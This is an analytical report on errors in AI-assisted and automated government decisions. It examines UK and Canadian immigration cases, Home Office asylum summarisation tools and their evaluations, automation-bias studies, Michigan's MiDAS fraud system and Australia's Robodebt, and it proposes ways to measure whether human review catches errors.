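Citron and Pasquale warn that predictive scoring systems can turn biased or arbitrary data into scores that stigmatise people. Citron also doubts that institutions will learn about both the people they wrongly clear and the people they wrongly flag. An investor would adjust or drop a stock-picking algorithm that lost money. Officials might likewise study and repair an airport screening system that let a terrorist board a plane, but they would probably leave it alone if it wrongly flagged a four-year-old as a possible terrorist. If they correct the system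 only when it misses a terrorist, it becomes harsher over time.

Refusals also leave institutions without evidence of their mistakes. If a department refuses a visa because software predicts that the applicant will overstay, it never learns whether that person would have left on time. It can count only the overstays among people it admitted. To address the dangers of scoring, Citron and Pasquale call for tests and a right to challenge scores. The argument for barring AI from such decisions is that tests may be unable to measure wrongful refusals, so an institution cannot show that its safeguards work.

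In the formula, closing a category of decisions to AI sets N to zero for AI decisions in that category. Human errors remain, so lasting errors fall only if people working without the tool leave fewer of them, which they could do even if they make more mistakes. Suppose a tool reduces harmful errors from 5% of decisions to 4.5%, but its opacity makes each group a quarter less likely to notice an error. Lasting errors among represented applicants then rise from 122 to about 139. Among unrepresented applicants they fall from about 239 to about 217, because those applicants were already overturning very few errors.

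A ban in this example would protect people with lawyers and leave people without them worse off. This weakens the argument that banning AI from decisions protects the people least able to check them. But the calculation leaves out that fewer successful challenges give the institution fewer chances to discover its mistakes, which could raise the error rate for everyone later.

Some people would object to the tool even if it reduced lasting errors in both groups. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a book chapter on automated adjudication, argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights even if some utilitarian theories predict they would be better off. For example, an asylum seeker who has waited a year might agree to an automated decision if the only alternative were another year's wait for a hearing, but on this argument, that consent would not make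 the arrangement acceptable.

Caputo accepts that AI should not make decisions that depend on contested values, such as how to weigh privacy against security. An AI system that settled such a question could make a political choice look like a technical result. The disagreement is over which decisions to exclude. Caputo says AI can improve decisions that apply standards to individuals, and counts immigration cases and disability claims among them. Open Rights Group says that asylum claims often depend on unique circumstances, so a tool may work worst for people whose cases fall outside the usual patterns.

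### Affected people should have AI of their own

The last approach is to give the weaker side better tools, which would not require the institution to cooperate. The best-developed version concerns US public defenders, the government-paid lawyers for criminal defendants who cannot afford their own. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* (2026), named after the constitutional right to a lawyer, argues that AI can restore capacity that public defenders have lost. Courts judge whether a defendant had effective help by the individual lawyer's performance, but a competent and diligent lawyer with hundreds of open cases may lack the time to read a file properly.

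The New Jersey public defender's office has built such a tool. Stammbach and Henderson describe a library of past briefs, motions and other documents that lawyers can search with AI and use as templates. Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the office, says it saves significant time. According to ABA Journal's *New Jersey introduces 'first-of-its-kind' AI tool for public defenders*, the office built its own system partly because commercial ones were not designed for the language, legal reasoning or security needs of public defence. The office hopes automating routine work will give lawyers more time with their clients.

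Not all public defenders share this enthusiasm. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 practitioners across the United States for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice*. They found that cost, restrictive office rules, risks to confidentiality and poor tools were holding back adoption. The researchers criticise proposals that ignore these working conditions, and set out task by task where AI can and cannot help. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but a tool that needs to read a client's file is little help to a defender who is not allowed to upload it.

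The hoped-for gain is larger for people without a lawyer. An AI assistant could compare a refusal letter with the original application and list the facts that do not match, as Adé did with the invented job duties. It could also check whether the cases cited by the other side exist, find the deadline and draft a request for reconsideration. This would raise d and c in the formula, and better evidence and clearer arguments might raise w too.

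Suppose AI raised the unrepresented applicants' chances of noticing and of contesting an error to 0.8 each, while their chance of winning stayed at 0.5. They would get 32% of the errors overturned, and lasting errors would fall from about 239 to 170. The second review would then pay for itself. But if judges came to distrust papers written with AI, and the chance of winning fell to 0.2, applicants would get only about 13% of the errors overturned, and about 218 would last. The agency would again have no financial reason to fund the review.

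Caputo's proposed appeals assistant would raise the same chances, but someone deciding whether to appeal has reason to want an assistant that the agency does not run. Caputo acknowledges that agencies could use AI explanations of their proposed rules to emphasise the benefits and play down the costs. An agency explaining its own refusals would have a similar temptation, especially if each successful appeal cost it money.

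Institutions will also have AI, often with more money to spend on it. Caputo expects ordinary people to benefit anyway, because well-funded organisations already have expert help and may gain less from additional help. Lou and Shin fear that those who already have expert help will gain more. Researchers often justify work on legal AI by its promise for people without lawyers, but the standard tests use questions for which legal experts have put the relevant facts in order and removed distractions. Good scores show what a model can do for a lawyer, but a tenant who does not know which facts matter may leave out the decisive one and get much less from the same model.

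Lou and Shin add that a lawyer can judge which answers to trust, while a person without legal training may accept a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative or confirms what they already believed. Bad advice could persuade people to accept wrong decisions, or to contest correct ones, harming themselves and others waiting for an appeal in the process.

Even with a very good assistant, the person harmed by an institution's errors still has to find them. That may be reasonable for a working-age visa applicant with a phone and a few free evenings, but it is much less reasonable for someone with dementia whose care depends on a mistaken summary. Supporters can answer that relatives, charities and public defenders could use the tools for that person, but somebody would still have to know there was a decision to check.

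### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The Home Office's assurances depend on reviewers catching errors, and a rule that reviewers must read everything does not show that they catch them. The rate at which they overrule the tool does not show this either, because a low rate could mean that the output is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. Giving reviewers files with known errors and counting how many they find would provide better evidence, as would having independent experts decide a sample of the same cases.

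Another disputed fact is how many people contest the errors that get past review. If most people with a good case contest the decision once they understand it, clear explanations and affordable AI help could remedy much of the harm. If most give up even then, the institution has to find the errors itself or stop using the tool.

Whether contesting an error works depends on how evenly courts respond. A judge might treat an invented citation as an honest mistake when it comes from a prosecutor but as an abuse of the court when it comes from a self-represented defendant. That would lower the defendant's chance of winning and weaken the prosecutor's reason to check. A judge who made allowance for the defendant's lack of training and held the prosecutor to the higher duty would have the opposite effect.

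It is also unclear how much AI helps the weaker side, and this may differ between settings. A benefit claimant disputing an agency's arithmetic gains from a tool that finds the mistake, whatever software the agency has. In a contested trial, each side's success depends partly on what the other can do, so defendants could make better arguments than before and still lose more often if prosecutors' arguments improved more.

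Citron's proposals, those of the Nevada County scholars, and Caputo's plan for audits all assume that legal duties change what institutions do. Fewer wrong decisions after a duty took effect, or more errors caught before they affected anyone, would support that assumption. A rise in published assessments would show only that institutions had produced the documents.

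## Do officials catch AI errors in immigration cases?

The British and Canadian governments respond to concerns about AI in immigration cases by saying that an official reads the file before deciding. The protection this gives depends on r, the share of harmful errors that the institution catches before it issues a decision. Neither government appears to have measured r. The Home Office has disclosed how often specialists found its AI summaries of asylum interviews unfit for use, but not how often caseworkers noticed. In three cases that came to light in 2026, a false statement ended up in the decision.

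### The Home Office's two tools

Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style assistant that answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country by finding and summarising passages from the department's own reports. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All asylum decision-makers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summariser in April 2026. Both tools write new text rather than just retrieving passages, so either can drop or reword an important fact.

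The caseworker has the summary and the full transcript. In the pilot, the summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each point came from, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple.

Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants can correct the record of their interview but may not see the AI summary. Suppose a woman tells the interviewer that police detained her twice, but the summary mentions only one detention. If her written statement also mentions two, a caseworker who relies on the summary may conclude that she has changed her story. Her refusal letter might then describe her account as inconsistent, and she would have no way of knowing that the summary was wrong.

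Applicants can more easily check the country reports. The main series, Country Policy and Information Notes, is public, and the Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* lists immigration judges and applicants among the notes' readers. An applicant's lawyer can therefore look up a note cited in a refusal letter, but not what the caseworker read about it in the search tool.

### What the pilot tested

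The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials of both tools in 2024. The summariser's trial ran for two eight-week periods in two offices. In the first period, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The trial therefore gives some idea of how often the tool failed, but it could not show whether caseworkers catch bad summaries, because the specialists had already removed those they judged bad.

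The department also reviewed a sample of the decisions and found that a similar proportion held up in both groups. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed. The department concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. That may be true when a specialist has vetted every output, but the review provides little evidence about what happens when a caseworker receives a summary with an error in it.

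In a survey after the first period, 23% of the 26 users who replied, probably six people, said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Critics often misquote this as 23% of caseworkers. It is unclear whether these doubts are bad news, because a caseworker who distrusts a summary has more reason to check the transcript.

The department interviewed 11 users to find out whether people were relying on the tool too much. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people who trust a machine too much are unlikely to realise it.

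A separate trial of the search tool had 50 users and a comparison group of 30 caseworkers. Users reported saving an average of 37 minutes per case. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country reports accurately and 5% were not. The evaluation does not give an error rate based on comparing the tool's answers with the reports.

The Home Office acknowledged that the trials were small, the offices were not representative and all its methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended a full evaluation after deployment. It later told Parliament that it had agreed its methods with the Cabinet Office.

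### Checks since the rollout

Every summary was checked in the pilot, but once all caseworkers had the summariser, the department's specialists reviewed only a sample. Illingworth reports that of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group calculates that 22% of the whole sample failed the first review and 15% failed the second.

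| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before caseworkers saw them | 203, perhaps 0.3% of the total |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% counting only second-review failures |

The tool may have got worse, but the rise from 9% to 22% does not prove it, because the two sets of figures measure different things. The Home Office's definition of failure, which Illingworth quotes, comes from a reply to a freedom of information request in September 2026. Reviewers score each summary on five criteria, but a summary can fail on only two. Relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, is not one of them. A summary could describe an applicant's journey accurately,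 leave out the torture that caused it, and still pass if the reviewer found it useful. The pilot did count missing information as a failure, but the later test could fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful.

It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. Open Rights Group calls the exercise dip sampling and complains that the department would not explain how it tests the tools. If the specialists chose at random, the true failure rate at first review was probably between 17% and 28%, and the lower rate between 10% and 20%. If they mostly chose summaries that already looked doubtful, the failure rate in ordinary cases could be much lower.

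The 0.3% figure depends on an estimate. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so its critics multiplied an average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000. If the tool produced only 20,000, the specialists checked about 1% of them.

A random sample of 203 summaries can give a rough failure rate for all 70,000, but it is too small to show whether the tool does worse for particular groups. If one applicant in twenty comes from a certain country, the sample would contain only about ten applicants from there. Sampling also doesn't correct mistakes in the summaries nobody checked, so almost all applicants depend on their caseworker to notice them.

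The search tool gets less scrutiny. In April 2026 the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that Home Office experts were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

### Whether caseworkers read past the summary

The government replies that people make the decisions. In October 2026, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson also said the department regularly monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations. Norris had earlier told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that the Home Office runs quality checks on whether they considered every document submitted in support of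 a claim.

In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's text against the original. Even a caseworker who reads a 50-page transcript from start to finish may not compare it with the summary, and may still miss a discrepancy. The quality check has the same gap, because a reviewer can confirm that the caseworker considered the transcript without establishing that the summary was right.

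The time saved in the pilot suggests that most caseworkers did not compare the summary with the transcript sentence by sentence, which would have added time. Those with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. But someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything, so Illingworth's claim that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript is too strong.

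Decisions do not appear to have sped up since the rollout. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that initial decisions per month fell by about 42% from April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing or in the mix of claims could account for this, so the figures do not show what caseworkers did with any time they saved.

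Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, there would have been 3,000 bad ones, or more than 400 for every report. Caseworkers may have noticed the others without reporting them, since someone who sees that a summary is useless can ignore it and read the transcript. Illingworth accepts that voluntary reporting misses a lot. The department can therefore learn almost nothing about r from the inbox.

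*An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* found that the department had also let routine quality checks on interviews and decisions lapse to clear a backlog. Withdrawn claims made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022, and only one of those withdrawals had gone through formal quality assurance. Neither AI tool existed then, so caseworkers' unaided decisions are not a proven standard of accuracy either.

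The borders inspectorate may look into the tools. It told WIRED that it could not yet confirm its topics for the coming year, but pointed to its earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied", Bot Mutiny reports. WIRED describes the tools as running on GPT-4, which OpenAI says it will retire in January 2027, so any inspection may have to deal with a different model. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but the figures from the pilot and the sample would no longer describe the tool in use.

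### Experiments on automation bias

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested more directly whether people defer to a machine. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants in the first two and 1,345 civil servants in the third. They gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert.

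This counts against the idea that officials are especially prone to trusting computers too much. However, the study compared two sources of advice, so participants could have trusted both too much. The civil servants also took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier than usual.

Doctors did worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. They could all see the images, so access to the evidence was not enough to protect them from a bad suggestion.

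Neither study tested written summaries of long interviews. A radiologist can see the whole image while considering the AI's suggestion, but a caseworker has to remember a detail from the transcript to notice that the summary left it out. The conflicting information in the Dutch experiments could also alert participants to an error, whereas an omission leaves no such sign. Caseworkers may find omissions harder to catch than the errors in either study, although those who interviewed the applicant themselves could compare the summary with their own memory.

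### Adé's refusal

The evidence that AI was involved is strongest in the case of Kémy Adé, the biomedical researcher whose job, according to Canada's immigration department, included wiring control circuits. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, by haroldbasset, quotes the Toronto Star on the department's letter, which disclosed the use of generative AI and said that an officer had verified the output and that AI had not been used to make or recommend a decision.

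If AI did invent the duties, that last assurance means little, because the tool would have supplied the reason for the refusal even though an officer made the decision.

The officer could have caught this error without specialist knowledge by comparing the duties in the letter with the job description in the application. The officer may never have made that comparison, or may have compared the letter with a generated summary of the application, in which case even a careful check could have found that everything matched. A mix-up with another applicant's file could also explain the mistake without any AI error. Adé's lawyer told the Star he would "love to see what the officer saw".

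The department reopened Adé's file at her lawyer's request, as Powell describes. This gave her another chance, but did not require the department to say publicly how the duties got into her letter or whether the same thing had happened to anyone else.

### The Moroccan country note

In a British case from July 2026, there is reason to suspect that AI was used, but no one has admitted it. A Moroccan woman who had fled to the UK with her child said she had been forced to marry as a child and had suffered rape and years of violence. She said her husband, whom she described as a powerful criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim, relying on a Country Policy and Information Note from July 2021. According to the refusal letter, the note showed that Morocco offered enough protection to women in her position.

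The Law Platform reports that an Upper Tribunal judge found the note was not in public records, and that the Home Office team that writes these notes could not confirm it had existed. The judge concluded that it apparently never had. He thought the references to it bore "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and said that if AI had invented the note, that would be an extremely serious failing.

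The Home Office later produced a different document, an internal country note that it had neither published nor disclosed in the case. An official may therefore have confused two kinds of note. But the internal note contained no general finding that women in her position would be safe in Morocco, so a wrong title would not explain the whole error. An official could have misread the note, or an AI tool could have misdescribed it.

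According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED did not report whether either of the Home Office's tools was involved. The policy search tool is an obvious possibility because it is meant to find and summarise these notes, but an official could also have used an ordinary chatbot. A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI.

This error should have been easy to catch, because the notes are public and a search for the title would have taken minutes. The caseworker evidently did not search, or did not act on the result. The Upper Tribunal normally hears appeals from a lower tribunal, so the false reference had probably also gone uncaught at an earlier hearing. The woman's appeal was still in progress in July. Meanwhile, she had to contest a refusal based on a document she could not answer because it did not exist.

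### Horvath v. Canada

The evidence that AI was involved is weakest in the case of Dezso Horvath, a Hungarian man who received asylum in Canada in 2016. In 2022 the border agency learned of a Hungarian arrest warrant against him for harassment, apparently of a former partner. Horvath said he had not known about the charge and that the police force he used to work for had invented it in retaliation. At the government's request, the Immigration and Refugee Board cancelled his refugee status in December 2024.

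The case depended on whether harassment counted as a "serious non-political crime", which would have barred him from refugee status. The board member quoted a Federal Court ruling, according to which Canadian courts had consistently held that it did. The member gave no reference for the quotation, and Justice Angus Grant, reviewing the decision in November 2026, found that no such ruling appeared to exist.

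The invented quotation was a serious error because it answered the main question in the case. Grant would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase of settled law. He wrote that he did not know where the quotation had come from or how much it had influenced the member, and found that it made the decision unreasonable. The member had also ignored Horvath's sentence of 180 hours of community service. Grant sent the case to a different decision-maker, according to Fleury (2026), in *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR*.

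When the quotation came up at the hearing, the government's lawyer admitted noticing the error too, but called it a typing mistake. Fleury notes that the judge gave the lawyer credit for the admission and rejected the explanation. It made little difference to Horvath that someone on the government's side had spotted the error, because the government still defended the decision. r does not increase when an employee notices an error but leaves it in place.

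Nobody raised AI in the proceedings. Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach he did not think the member had used it. The government had given the board a large volume of case law, and Ivanyi thought the member had misunderstood it and been careless. The board's direction to members not to use AI is consistent with Ivanyi's view, but does not prove that this member obeyed it.

### Proving that AI caused an error

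In all three cases, the institution could probably have determined from its own records what role AI played. A log of an official's prompts and the tool's outputs would show whether the false statement first appeared in an output, and successive drafts of the decision would show whether an official added it later. Applicants have neither the log nor the drafts, and the Home Office has refused to publish even the standing instructions it gives the summariser.

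Without such records, people infer AI use from the kind of mistake, which is unreliable because false citations predate chatbots. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that an outside audit found inaccurate citations in rulings by the court that overturned Horvath's decision, and that the court's chief justice promised to review them. An inaccurate citation may just have a wrong page number, so the audit alone doesn't show that judges rely on invented cases or that AI was involved.

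Some AI errors don't look like AI errors. If a summary leaves out an applicant's second arrest and the caseworker doesn't notice, the refusal letter won't mention the arrest. The applicant will assume that the caseworker ignored the evidence or didn't believe it. The AI errors that become public are therefore likely to over-represent cases with a strange job description or a missing document, and to leave out omissions like this one.

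Horvath's case shows that a person can win without proving where the error came from. Grant needed to know only that the quotation was false and that it mattered. This is a large advantage for applicants, who would otherwise need the institution's records to get a decision overturned. But the ruling doesn't establish whether a member misread the case law, which better training for that member would remedy, or a tool invented the quotation. If a tool did, other decisions may contain similar ones, and somebody should look for them.

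### How to measure whether review works

The Home Office could run two studies to measure how well its caseworkers catch errors. The first would use closed cases, so that no applicant's future depended on it. Researchers would prepare four versions of each file: one with an accurate summary, one with a summary containing a false statement, one with a summary missing an important fact, and one with no summary. They would assign these at random to caseworkers during routine training. The caseworkers would work at their usual pace and would not be told which summaries contained errors.

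The main measure should be the decision and the reasons for it, not whether the caseworker flagged the summary. If decisions made with a flawed summary were as good as those made with no summary, human review would be working. If caseworkers caught false statements but missed omissions, a rule to check the summary's claims would not be enough. Adding transcript references to half of the summaries would show whether the references help. They might help more with false statements than with omissions, since a missing fact has no reference to follow.

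In an invented example, caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of strong claims when they have no summary, 8% when they have an accurate one and 30% when they have a flawed one. If 15% of summaries are flawed, they wrongly refuse 11.3% of the claims overall, slightly more than without the tool. If 5% are flawed, they wrongly refuse 9.1%, slightly fewer than without it. To judge the tool, the department would therefore need to know how much accurate summaries help, as well as how many summaries are flawed and how well caseworkers review them. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, acknowledges an argument that AI could in principle reduce errors in asylum decisions, where researchers have often found bias and arbitrariness.

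The second study would test the tool on live claims. The department would randomly assign new claims to caseworkers with and without the tool, and independent experts would assess a sample of the decisions against the full files. The experts should not know which caseworkers had the tool. Appeal results could not replace this expert review, because they leave out people who give up without appealing.

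This study would need to be much larger than the pilot. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 7%, the experts would have to assess about 2,200 decisions in each group. Assessing that many would be expensive but feasible for a department that handles thousands of claims a month. However, Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office now uses the tools in every asylum decision, so it would have to take them away from some caseworkers to create a comparison group. Before April 2026, it could have created one more easily by introducing the summariser in some offices a few months earlier than in others.

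## Do benefit claimants get wrong automated decisions corrected?

When an official fails to catch an error, the person it harms can usually appeal, and governments often cite this right when they defend automated decisions. Measuring what share of errors appeals correct requires counting the errors that nobody contested, and agencies seldom look for those. Benefit programmes offer some of the best evidence because lawsuits and public inquiries have forced several agencies to reopen old files. Most of these programmes used rule-based automation. Only the Dutch tax authority used machine learning, in which software learns from data what to look for.

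### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants, describes MiDAS as following fixed if-then rules that could not establish a claimant's intent. Yet state law allowed the agency to find fraud only if a claimant had intentionally misrepresented or omitted information.

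MiDAS first compared employers' wage reports with benefit payments. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency asked them to break the figure down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages in every week they received benefits.

The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and had them choose a reason why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even if they had denied lying. So did anyone who answered that another person had filed the claim or reported for them.

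Claimants had 10 days to answer a questionnaire online or 14 by post, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud. Federal reviewers found that most of the fraud cases they examined rested on an unreturned questionnaire, which many people may never have seen. The agency's emails asked them to check their online account without mentioning fraud, and MiDAS could go back six years, to claims that had long since ended. When letters came back undelivered, the agency kept using the same address.

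A claimant had to repay the benefits and, if the overpayment was $500 or more, a penalty of four times that amount. A $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt, with interest of 1% a month. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for payment, and the agency could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

One of the five claimants faced a demand based on wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency claimed an overpayment of $4,706 and added a penalty of $18,824. The identical figures suggest that they were averages, but she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so the finding may have been correct. Another claimant had probably moved before the agency sent her questionnaire. She later gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter where she was living, but it never sent the questionnaire again. She won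 a late appeal in May 2017.

### How many errors the Michigan appeals corrected

After settling an earlier lawsuit, the agency reviewed all the fraud findings from those two years that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed in the review |
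|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer, not appealed | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer and referred to an investigator, not appealed | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Outside the review |

In total, the agency overturned 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). About 7% of all the cases had gone through an appeal. Even if claimants had won every appeal, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings. The product d × c × w in the formula for lasting errors was therefore at most about 0.1.

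Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The correction rate was therefore low because people did not notice the findings or did not contest them. In the review, the agency reversed 85% of the computer's uncontested findings, which suggests that people who stay silent often have good cases.

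Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unreturned questionnaire, whatever the claimant had done. The 43,928 reversals are best understood as fraud findings that the agency could not support. For a debt with a fourfold penalty, though, removing the penalty cut the original bill by 80%.

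The full review supports an error rate of 85% for uncontested decisions by the computer and 70% for all uncontested findings. Many accounts give a higher rate of 93%, which comes from an early state review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) applies the 93% figure to the whole system.

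The agency reversed 44% of investigators' findings, a lower rate than for the computer's. Staff could follow the same logic trees as the software, so their involvement did not guarantee independent judgement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through the review of these cases, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. In another 7.5%, the agency had received relevant information after its decision but had not acted on it.

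It is unclear how many cases the computer decided alone. In its review, the agency attributed 64% of the uncontested findings to the computer. In connection with the lawsuit settlement, however, it estimated that only about 14.8% of all findings might have come from what the claimants called auto-adjudication. The five later claimants dropped their original argument that people hardly ever reviewed the findings and argued instead that the reviews were cursory.

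The notices discouraged appeals. Claimants received two notices with the same title but often different case numbers, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally. Both also left out claimants' right to appeal late for a good reason. Some people first learned of the fraud finding when the government took their tax refund. But not every missed deadline was the agency's fault. One claimant said she had not known about her questionnaire, although someone had opened her online account 22 times before the agency found fraud.

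Appeals were also slow. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge, which included disputes that did not involve fraud, peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). SBAM reports that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The agency had little financial reason to look for wrongful findings.

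Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August, 22 months after introducing them. The US Department of Labor then found that the agency's practices broke federal law, the state auditor criticised its notices, and Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review of every case. The agency finished that review in August 2017, almost four years after the first findings. Two months later, hundreds of people were still waiting for the state to clear them, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017).

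### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt, Australia's rule-based scheme for calculating welfare debts, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services spread a person's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits it had paid. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

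Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. Under the rules in this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, so she is entitled to everything she received. But averaging her annual income of $26,000 makes it look as though she earned $1,000 every fortnight.

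| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,850. The calculation would be correct for someone who had earned $1,000 every fortnight while on benefit and reported none of it. Both people have the same annual income, so their tax records don't show the difference. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many benefit recipients move in and out of work.

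To clear the debt, the woman would have to show what she earned each fortnight, typically with payslips or bank statements. If the debt notice was sent in 2016 about work in 2010, those records would be about six years old, and the employer might have closed. The department needed only her annual earnings to raise the debt, though it could have asked employers for fortnightly records first.

Some recipients could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Indicators on some people's files should have excluded them from the scheme or got them more help, but the indicators often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. The department also passed some debts to private collection agencies.

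Some people appealed and won. Bill Shorten, who became minister for government services after a change of government, told Parliament that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had questioned the legal basis of averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. These decisions did not stop the scheme, because the department could accept a loss in one person's case and keep averaging everyone else's income.

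According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission into Robodebt found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's first-tier decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the government did not appeal, which shielded it from publicity. Galanter had described how a repeat player can settle weak cases to avoid an unfavourable precedent, and here the government avoided one by not appealing its losses.

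The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, on top of their other work. Someone had to be responsible for looking for patterns, which would not have required reading every decision. She also had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

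Caputo argues that one successful challenge can expose a fault shared by thousands of decisions, but whether the other decisions get corrected depends on what the agency does when it loses. Tribunal members repeatedly identified Robodebt's one simple flaw, yet the scheme continued for another three years.

Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 did not stop the scheme either. In November 2019, about four years after it began, the government abandoned debts based solely on averaging. By then a benefit recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought a test case in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

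The New Daily reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The scheme's fault was that averaging could not prove an overpayment, so some of the 381,000 may have been overpaid. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), royal commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

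### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

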